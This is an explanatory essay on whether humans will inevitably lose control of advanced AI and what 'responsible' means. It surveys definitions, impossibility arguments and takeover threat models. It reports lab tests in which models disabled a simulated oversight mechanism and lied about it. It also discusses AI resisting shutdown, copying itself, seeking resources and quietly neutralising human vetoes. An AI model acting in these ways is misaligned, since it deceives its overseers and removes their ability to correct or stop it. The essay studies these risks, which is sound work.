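# Is losing control of advanced AI inevitable, and who is responsible for the risk?

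## What "loss of control", "inevitable" and "responsible" mean

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A California law, Senate Bill 53, counts it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced systems should report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots) treats it as a systemic risk. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on. Some writers hold that humans will lose control of machines more capable than themselves whatever anyone does. Others think that people can keep control, or that the danger comes from the people who build, sell and misuse the machines. Much of this disagreement is about words,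 because people use "inevitable" and "responsible" in several senses and switch between them.

People worried about losing control of machines long before AI existed. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in which he argued that machines were developing faster than any animal and that people, who already spent their days tending them, would end up dependent on them. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 talk, in which he said to expect machines to take control at some stage, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in *Erewhon* never do. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure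 its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most AI safety researchers now work on problems closer to Wiener's fear of a badly chosen purpose than to Butler's fear of dependence.

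### Loss of control

*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines loss of control much as above: advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is more exact about the last condition and says that regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency plan on the distinction between these two cases, since people can still regain control in the first. Even the second need not mean extinction, because people might live on indefinitely in a marginal position, without directing what happens in the world.

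Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems undermine the measures that people use to oversee them, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Tegmark and colleagues include both forms. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to the active form and mention the passive form only in a footnote. When they judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring about loss of control, they were assessing whether AI systems could defeat their overseers. Their assessment is very little evidence of whether companies and ministries are becoming unable to do without AI systems.

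*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) keeps the previous year's definition and describes two further routes to loss of control. One is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. This is the passive form of loss of control on the scale of a civilisation. The other is deliberate release, in which somebody may choose to set loose a highly autonomous agent, an AI system that plans and acts with little or no supervision. The paper points to existing projects in which agents earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. In such a case, the person who releases the agent has decided to do without oversight, so there is no overseer for the agent to outwit.

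Some definitions are looser. The European code, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be lasting. Read literally, it might cover a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download and so cannot recall it. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date", and on the broadest reading a chatbot that gets round a single guardrail already counts. *Signals in the Noise* proposes treating loss of control as a matter of degree, varying in severity and in how it unfolds over time.

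Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, have a more basic complaint: researchers keep defining the loss and never the thing lost. Their proposal is that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions (nobody controls the sunrise). On this account a person, a company or a whole society needs four things to be in control:

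- the ability to choose goals, and to change them when they fail;
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings throw up;
- subordinates and tools whose own goals fit the larger one.

A heating system with a perfect thermostat and a feeble boiler fails on capacity as soon as a blizzard arrives.

Control exists at several levels, from day-to-day operations to long-term strategy and ideals, and at several scales, from one person to humanity. Losing it at one level does not necessarily mean losing it at the next. Klarna, a payments company, replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant. The assistant handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human agents. Service in unusual cases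 then got much worse, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Chin and colleagues treat this as a loss of control, and it fits their definition because the company could no longer do something it wanted to do and used to be able to do. The software was nowhere near superintelligent and had not taken control of anything.

The reframing is useful because it separates losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to shape the world, and so allows that people might keep what they care about without directly controlling every machine. But Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it includes missed trains and lost elections, and they accept that loss of control in this sense is inevitable. They think the important question is whether a failure is recoverable, which is close to the test in the Safety Report. The dispute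 over inevitability is about severe and lasting loss of control at the scale of humanity.

### Superintelligence, alignment and the sources of risk

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. In their glossary, Tegmark and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive work about as well as humans do. Predicting AGI within a few years is therefore not the same as predicting superintelligence.

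Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Tegmark and colleagues observe that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice alignment research is about behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how a system can behave as intended in training without having learned the intended goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent still navigated the level well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location. Alignment is distinct from control, which is people's ability to stop or redirect a system when it does something they did not intend. People might be unable to correct even a well-aligned system, which would be fine as long as it stayed aligned.

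Researchers sort the sources of risk in slightly different ways. Chin and colleagues mention a common division into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, whereas Bengio and colleagues use malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count loss of control as a malfunction. Most risks fall under a few headings, including misuse, accidents and structural risk. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when criminals use one to write malicious code. An accident is harm that nobody wanted, from a system that fails or that people deploy carelessly. In one mild case, Air Canada's chatbot issued discounts against company policy. Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives and competition among many actors, even if none of them intends it. For example, a firm that would prefer to test its system for another six months may release it early because its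 rivals will release theirs.

The remaining source is an AI system that acts on aims of its own, against what people want. The evidence for this comes mainly from laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues report one set of tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Because a person wrote those instructions, careless wording was partly responsible, and this source can be hard to separate from accident.

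All four are causes, and any of them may lead to loss of control, which is an outcome. A person might order a system to escape oversight, out of malice or because they believe humans ought to have less control over AI. Competition might lead people to let a poorly tested system run a power grid. Showing that people are the source of the danger therefore doesn't show that AI systems will stay under control.

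### Inevitable

The statement that loss of control is inevitable usually runs together three claims:

1. Nobody could control a superintelligence.
2. Somebody will build one.
3. Therefore humans will lose control.

The claim that loss of control is inevitable depends on two others, that a superintelligence could not be controlled and that one will be built. Writers who defend the first of these offer impossibility arguments, some of them mathematical, which might be sound even if no superintelligence ever exists. The second is a claim about engineering, money and politics. Its strongest form rests on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt to it.

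The relation between the claims can be put as a formula:

P(loss) = P(built) × P(lost if built)

P(built) is the probability that somebody builds a superintelligence, and P(lost if built) is the probability that humans lose control once it exists. Suppose that someone puts each at 0.9. Then the chance of losing control is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a very gloomy figure from a person who is certain of neither factor. Now suppose that someone else finds the case against controlling a superintelligence just as persuasive, but doubts that anyone will manage to build one, and puts P(built) at 0.2. The answer is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A third person who expects superintelligence and trusts the engineers gets the same 0.18, from 0.9 × 0.2. These last two would agree on the size of the risk and on hardly anything else, including what to do about it. (The numbers are for illustration and are nobody's estimates.)

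The formula covers only loss of control to a superintelligence. If people can also lose control to lesser systems, as the passive route and the argument of Chin and colleagues suggest, the formula needs a second term, which is the probability that nobody builds a superintelligence times the probability of losing control anyway. If that second probability is 0.1, the estimate of the person who doubted that superintelligence would arrive rises from 0.18 to 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

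P(built) also depends on the period it covers. A constant 5% chance each year comes to about 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty, so "somebody will build one" is easy to defend if the speaker gives no date. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same, but a treaty or a technical dead end would change it.

P(lost if built) also depends on what people do. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do damage. Developers influence the propensity through training, though at present imperfectly, and whoever grants a system its permissions decides much of its access and opportunity. An argument that control is impossible therefore has to show that no way of training or deploying a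 superintelligence would be enough, which is harder than showing that the present way is not. Some of the sceptics whom Bengio and colleagues cite think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, which is mostly a doubt about P(built). Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, which is a doubt about P(lost if built). Evidence of rapid progress in AI should trouble the first group much more than the second.

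An outcome is inevitable only if people can't prevent it, so a high probability alone doesn't make it inevitable. For example, a disaster with a 95% chance of happening isn't inevitable if governments could cut that chance to 40%.

### Responsible

A Starbucks Korea promotion helps distinguish four meanings of responsibility. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, which Chin and colleagues recount, staff had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a rhyming phrase, and the tool produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting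 it for approval. After a boycott, the chief executive lost their job.

The first sense of "responsible" is causal. The AI tool helped to cause the harm, and so did the person who typed the request and those who approved the campaign with little scrutiny. Something can cause harm without understanding it, so a machine can be responsible in this sense, as a storm can.

To deserve blame, on the usual view, a person must also have been able to act otherwise and have known, or should have known, what might happen. The approvers who never opened the attachments seem blameworthy by this test, but the tool does not, unless we are willing to say that it should have known better. When no person foresaw or controlled a machine's behaviour, it may seem that nobody meets these conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

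Legal liability is a third matter, because a legal system can make someone pay for a harm without finding them at fault. For example, in a case about the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, a German court recently held that the company that designs, trains and operates such a system is liable for damage caused by new statements the system generates.

In the fourth sense, to be responsible is to have a duty to prevent a harm that has not happened yet, even if you would not cause it. Governments have this kind of duty to protect people from floods. People often mean this when they say that AI companies or states are responsible for the risk of losing control, because the severe kind of loss has not happened, so there is nobody yet to blame or sue for it.

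Beliefs about inevitability affect these senses differently. A duty to prevent something requires some power to prevent it, so anyone who thinks that humans will lose control whatever anybody does must also think that no one has a duty to stop it, though people might still have a duty to delay it or soften the result. The effect on blame depends on what is said to be inevitable. If nobody could control a superintelligence, a developer who knows this and builds one anyway has less excuse than one who took a gamble. But if somebody will build one in any case, a developer can offer the excuse that another company would have gone ahead had it held back.

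## The view that a superintelligence cannot be controlled

On the view that nobody could control a superintelligence, P(lost if built), the chance that humans lose control once one exists, is 1 or very close to it. Some computer scientists defend this view with a theorem about what programs can compute. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will have to give up either safety or control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that a superintelligence would be too fast and too capable for humans to have meaningful control. All of them write as though control were impossible, but some of their arguments support much stronger conclusions than others.

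### Predicting whether a program will do harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no program could inspect a superintelligence and always stop it when it was about to harm someone, while letting it run otherwise. The paper argues that this would be true even if people had written, in a precise programming language, a perfect set of rules for keeping humans from harm.

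Their proof builds on a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s. Some programs finish and others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to work out which will happen for any program and any input. A standard proof that no program can do this supposes that one exists, called Halt. A second program could then take the text of any program, use Halt to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input, and run for ever if the answer is yes or stop if it is no. When the second program is given its own text, it runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

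Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm by a reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the old one:

1. Suppose there is a program Harm(R, D) that always answers correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a program called HaltHarm(T, I) with two instructions. The first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anybody. The second carries out some action that harms people.
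3. The computer gets to the second instruction only if T finishes. So HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So Harm cannot exist.

For example, suppose T is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that there is no such number. HaltHarm would then hurt people only if Goldbach was wrong, so a perfect harm-checker would have to settle his conjecture to decide whether to let even a two-line program run.

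To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine and its surroundings are complex enough for it to run any program on any input, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

The proof is mathematically correct, but nothing in it depends on intelligence, and HaltHarm can be a very simple program. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. But a student can write a program that accepts one password and prove that it accepts no other. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not proofs about particular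 programs.

The paper's own illustration of how hard the problem is has since become a good example of this. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify them all. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the best known five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others remained which nobody had proved would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, and the champion kept its title. The general problem is as undecidable as ever, but people settled these cases one at a time. (With six states the record is already more than 10^36534 steps, so nobody should expect this to go on for long.)

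People could also refuse to run any program that they can't prove safe. Harm has to answer yes or no and be right every time. A more cautious checker could also answer "cannot tell", and its operators could run only the programs it had cleared. It would reject HaltHarm for containing a harmful instruction, even when T never finishes and the instruction would never run. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but it would not clear a harmful one, and the theorem does not rule it out. It doesn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which calls a machine containable only if people can block the harmful runs and allow all the others. Sealing the machine in a room with no connection to the outside fails that definition for the same reason. It requires no prediction, but people would get nothing useful out of the machine.

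They answer that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted kinds of program and input, such as train scheduling. They think a superintelligence could not help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, as people would want it to, under the same restrictions. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering, not a theorem. *Provably safe systems* (2023) takes the opposite view and proposes building AGI that provably meets requirements people specify, with advanced AI doing much of the proving. Developers would need to define harm mathematically and prove things about networks whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. The paper offers a list of challenge problems, so it is a research programme and does not yet provide reassurance. It also argues that no other path guarantees safe,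 controlled AGI, so the two papers take similar positions on the value of ordinary testing.

The computability argument shows that no general method can guarantee safety for every program and still let all the harmless ones run. It doesn't follow that people will lose control. Most bridges stand for a century, though nobody can guarantee that they will. The lack of a guarantee means only that P(lost if built) is greater than 0, whereas "control will be lost" means that it is 1. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less concede this when they observe that people have run billions of programs on connected devices without a formal guarantee of safety and without disaster. They doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, but accept that computability theory can't settle the matter.

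### Yampolskiy's choice between safety and control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) objects that a whole field of research assumes the control problem can be solved, though nobody has shown that it can. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they spend years on it. He defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that simpler systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, can be fully controllable.

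He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
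- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It drives to the gym, because the passenger could do with the exercise.

Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control a passenger could have over a self-driving car: explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated. The passenger gives up more of the decision with each one. He argues that explicit control is unsafe because people give foolish, ambiguous and malicious orders, and that delegated control isn't control at all. Implicit and aligned control give up some control for some safety and guarantee neither. He concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

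Yampolskiy also offers a paradox against explicit control, in which a person orders the machine to disobey. Obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and vice versa, so the machine can't consistently do either. He concludes that it is uncontrolled whatever it does. The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every sentence that someone might phrase as an order. But a contradictory order, like telling a calculator to divide by zero, doesn't describe a result that the person could have got. Chin and colleagues define control to cover only attainable goals, so by their definition, failing to get a result is no loss of control in either case.

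Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control concerns a proposal once made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI alignment. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy calls humanity as it is H₀ and this more developed humanity H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. If the machine serves H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, present-day people must live under the values of strangers, who may have concluded, for instance, that it is wrong to have children. This objection applies only to a particular proposal, however, because people could ask a machine to help them without letting it choose what they should value.

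The supposed trade-off between safety and control is weaker in the middle of the list than at the ends. A car that pulls over to the hard shoulder is safer than one that stops in the fast lane. Its passengers give up a choice they didn't want, but most would say that the car did what they asked. A designer could similarly allow a system a good deal of discretion about how to carry out a request and very little about whether to carry it out. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines a property along these lines, called shutdown instructability, and proves that a system with it would shut down when appropriate, preserve its user's autonomy and avoid harming the user. This is some evidence against the claim that safety and control exclude each other in principle, but it doesn't show how to train a superintelligence that has the property.

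Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends heavily on the standard he sets. He sets out to prove that nobody can have both safety and control with 100% certainty, and he argues that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet he allows that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control over it, and that such a system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. Elsewhere he calls disaster almost guaranteed, but his claim is that misaligned AI is the only possible outcome without an effective safety programme, which leaves open what happens if there is one.

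Yampolskiy supports the case with limits from other fields. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby showed that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces, and Ashby and Roger Conant later proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. But people can also limit what the system is able to do. An AI system that may only answer yes or no, or only open and close one valve, gives its overseers a much smaller range of behavior to respond to. Such a restriction makes the system less useful, as sealing it in a room does, and works only while it holds.

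Yampolskiy reviews opinions on both sides and quotes at length one of the best objections, which is Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He adds that people use "impossible" both for what they have proved can't be done and for what they can't see how to do. Yampolskiy says he is looking for proofs, but most of the evidence he gathers consists of opinions that control is hopeless and theorems about other matters, which he usually applies to superintelligence by analogy.

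One purported proof in his collection concerns all AI systems rather than any single one. Suppose a developer has produced an advanced AI and proved it safe. Somebody could copy the program, strip out the safety measures and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. Or a rival could independently develop an equally capable system that never had such measures. It follows that making one system safe doesn't make every system safe, which is important. But the argument assumes that somebody succeeds in copying and distributing the program, which computer security, law or the cost of hardware might prevent. It therefore gives a reason to worry about people, but it doesn't prove that control must fail.

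### Small risks over a long time

Yampolskiy has compared a superintelligence that stays safe for ever to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". Ashby made a similar comparison in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, and drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote that the law of conservation of energy must have looked purely negative at first, but turned out to be of the greatest value to engineers, who gave up on engines with no losses and built good ones with small losses. This won't reassure someone who thinks a single failure of control would be final, because then even a small chance of failure matters if people take the risk repeatedly.

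Repetition is the best way of getting from "control might fail" to "control will fail", and the arithmetic is simple. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chances of permanently losing control in each year, given that people have kept it until then. The chance of still being in control after n years is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If the chance of failure is 1% every year, and each year is independent of the others, the probability of getting through a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 0.37, so the chance of failure is about 63%. Over 500 years it is more than 99%. Any constant yearly risk approaches certainty over time, though a smaller one takes longer.

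If the yearly chance of losing control starts at 1% and halves each year, to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, the yearly chances never add up to more than 2%, and the probability of never losing control is about 98%. The risk never reaches exactly zero, so control is never guaranteed, but it very probably lasts for ever.

If every yearly chance of failure is below 1, failure is certain in the long run if and only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. This can happen even if the risk keeps falling. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. But the chance of failure would take roughly 10^30 years to reach 50%, which is far longer than the Sun will last.

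| Chance of losing control each year | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Certain |
| 0.01% every year | 1% | Certain |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | Certain, but absurdly late |
| 1%, then halving each year | 2% | 2% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a rate for superintelligence. But they show that an event can be "certain in the end" whether its risk this century is 63% or 1%, and those risks would call for very different policies. The same reasoning also applies to nuclear war, which is certain to happen eventually if its yearly chance stays constant. Anyone who isn't resigned to nuclear war must think that people can lower that chance.

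The calculation also depends on the assumption that the years are independent. Suppose that one design in ten has a hidden flaw that gives it a 10% chance of failing each year, that the rest are sound, and that people can't tell which kind they have. The chance of failure in the first year is 1%, as before (a tenth of 10%). But after a century it is about 10%, not 63%, because sound designs never fail and a design that has lasted many years is probably sound. If most of the danger lies in whether developers get the design right at the start, the risk is concentrated in the early years and compounding adds little to it. The total risk is still high if most designs are flawed.

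Whether loss of control is inevitable therefore depends on whether the yearly chance of it shrinks fast enough. Yudkowsky set much the same test when he said an impossibility proof would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds in which an AI modifies itself. Yampolskiy doesn't give such a proof. His curves show control falling as capability rises, which would mean a growing yearly risk, but he bases them on his argument, not on data.

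The risk may rise over time, because each round of self-modification and each additional system is another opportunity for error. If 100 independent systems each have a 0.01% chance of failure a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1% a year. The risk may also fall, because developers learn from failures that they survive and trustworthy AI systems could help to check new ones. Optimists such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expect engineers to refine safety gradually, as they did with jet engines. So the argument shows that people can't keep control for ever if the risk stays at a fixed level, however low. Whether they could reduce the risk quickly enough is an open question, mostly about engineering and institutions.

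### Aguirre and meaningful human control

The third line of argument relies less on guarantees and more on what a superintelligence would be like to deal with. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, an essay that came out in November of that year, maintains that such a system would absorb power from the people who built it instead of giving them more. He says that meaningful human control requires five properties:

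- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing;
- goal modification, so that they can change what it is aiming at;
- behavioural boundaries, so that they can set limits on what it does;
- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular decision;
- emergency shutdown.

This definition is more exact than most uses of "control", but it is demanding. If a system must have all five properties, people lose meaningful control as soon as it lacks one. Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes today's neural networks as largely unexplainable masses of numbers, so on a strict reading they already fail on comprehensibility. People can still retrain them and switch them off. Proving that a superintelligence would lack one of the properties therefore wouldn't be enough to show that people would have no clear way to regain control. The last two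 properties probably matter most for whether they could.

Aguirre's first reason for thinking that people could not have this kind of control is that control is adversarial, setting people against a system that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this can be true even if the system isn't hostile. If people can change or end whatever goal a system is pursuing, then, other things equal, the goal is more likely to succeed if people are less likely to use that power. A system with almost any goal therefore has a reason to make human intervention less likely, and it could do so without hurting anyone, for example by being indispensable or by keeping people satisfied. Even a system that sincerely aimed at human welfare might have such a reason. At the extreme, people would still formally hold a veto but could never use it in practice.

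The paper acknowledges that much of this is an older argument about self-protection under a new name. The argument applies only if the system treats its goal as settled, the goal does not itself depend on the veto-holder's survival and welfare, and the system gives no weight to the possibility that a human who overrules it has noticed a mistake. A system built to treat human correction as evidence about what it ought to be doing would not meet the last condition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building roughly this kind of system. So control need not be adversarial for every design. The difficulty is building a system that gives human correction this weight and continues to do so as it becomes more capable.

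*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the position of a superintelligence under human control as paradoxical, since it would accept constraints that it could overcome. Getting it to genuinely value accepting them would require solving the alignment problem. It might instead conclude by its own reasoning that keeping human trust serves everyone best. The paper considers this unreliable, citing Roman dictators and modern emergency powers, which have tended to expand when the conditions restraining them weakened. People could at least threaten to remove a dictator, but that might not work on a superintelligence.

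Aguirre's second reason is meant to hold even if alignment is perfect. He imagines a human chief executive whose rapidly growing company runs 50 times faster than they do. While this person slept for eight hours, 400 hours would pass at the company, or ten 40-hour weeks. In a 2,000-hour working year, the company would get 40 hours of the chief executive's attention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, continues the story in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025). The staff mean well, but they can't wait weeks for each answer, so they find ways to make decisions without their boss until the company more or less runs itself. Clark calls the analogy "quite persuasive", and it is persuasive partly because the chief executive loses control even though the staff are loyal.

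This is a very strong argument against supervising every decision, but people often control things that they don't supervise in detail. A company's board may meet only a few times a year, yet it sets budgets, commissions audits and can dismiss the chief executive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that effective control doesn't require people to approve each action by hand, because they can limit a system's permissions in advance, monitor it automatically and rehearse their response to failures. They would still need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the system. Boards can meet these conditions because auditors and employees think at the same speed as the managers they watch. For a superintelligence, the auditors would have to be AI systems too, and people would then have to trust those auditors. That is still a problem,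 but possibly an easier one, since a system that only checks another's work may need less freedom to act.

It also isn't obvious how bad losing control would be if the AI were perfectly aligned. If the company does exactly what its slow chief executive would have wanted, the chief executive has lost control in Aguirre's sense but may have nothing to complain about, except that there would be no remedy if the alignment later failed. Aguirre's second reason supports the conclusion that detailed human control would become nominal, which would be catastrophic only if the adversarial argument also held or alignment failed in some way.

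The remaining reason is the circumstances in which companies are building AI. They are racing one another, they save money by delegating more to the systems, and autonomous systems may spread beyond the organisation that made them. These conditions could make emergency shutdown harder. In *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*, Aguirre suggests that people may one day be no more able to switch off their AI systems than to switch off social media or the internet. A capable agent might copy itself or lie to avoid being shut down. People might also keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services without it, a possibility *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises too. All this makes people more likely to lose control. But laws or agreements could change how companies compete and delegate, so this part of the case can't show that a superintelligence is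 uncontrollable by its nature.

Aguirre's abstract calls superintelligent systems "fundamentally uncontrollable", but his considered position is more limited. He allows that developers might in theory be able to build a controlled superintelligence from formally verified systems, if they worked with extreme care and increased its capability only gradually. He thinks that this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities, and that developers are far closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it. His institute's newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), likewise limits the claim to "the current development path". Aguirre's claim is therefore that control would probably fail, which is weaker than saying that control is impossible. It is still arguably more worrying than the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, because a theorem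 that rules out perfect prediction is compatible with a very small risk, and Aguirre thinks the risk is large. He also thinks that humans can avoid losing control, and argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments can still prevent anyone from building such a system.

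## The view that present methods lead to catastrophe by default

In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone. Unlike the impossibility proofs, their prediction applies only to systems built "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Lawfare's review). In principle, people could find better techniques or decide not to build a superintelligence. On their view, P(lost if built) is therefore close to 1 for one family of methods, while P(built) depends on what people decide. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes a more cautious version of the argument and includes numerical estimates.

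### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* makes much the same case as the book.

The argument starts with how developers make AI systems. Engineers write a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the resulting systems as "grown, not crafted". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared designing the algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, since people understand the procedure far better than what it produces. Programmers can usually trace a fault in conventional software to particular lines of code, but can't do this with a neural network. MIRI adds that a network has no separate circuits for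 bad behaviour either, because the same planning ability is useful in one setting and dangerous in another.

The next step in the argument is that training doesn't determine a system's aims. Training rewards behaviour, and several different aims can produce the same behaviour, as with the video-game agent that learned to go where the coin usually was. MIRI's main example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them survive at first but stopped helping once junk food was available. MIRI distinguishes between choosing the right goal for a system (outer alignment) and getting any chosen goal into it (inner alignment), and thinks developers are very far from solving the second problem.

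The comparison with evolution is imperfect. As Carlsmith points out, humans can steer many parts of the process that produces an AI system, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Developers can also test a model and retrain it. MIRI replies that developers are testing the model's behaviour, and that a model may answer an ethics test correctly without having the values its answers describe.

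A system without goals might not be very dangerous, but MIRI argues that a system that can complete long tasks will act as if it has goals. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, yet it finds a new route to checkmate whenever its opponent blocks the old one. A system that could run an engineering project for months would similarly have to keep finding ways round obstacles.

People can be obstacles too, because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in papers published in 2008 and 2012. Suppose a system's goal is to get a ball to the top of a hill. The system has reason to resist shutdown and protect its goal, as in the argument about the human veto, and to gather energy and money, which would help it move the ball. It would have reason to do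 the same things if its goal were to prove theorems or sell shoes. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stop anyone from doing so.

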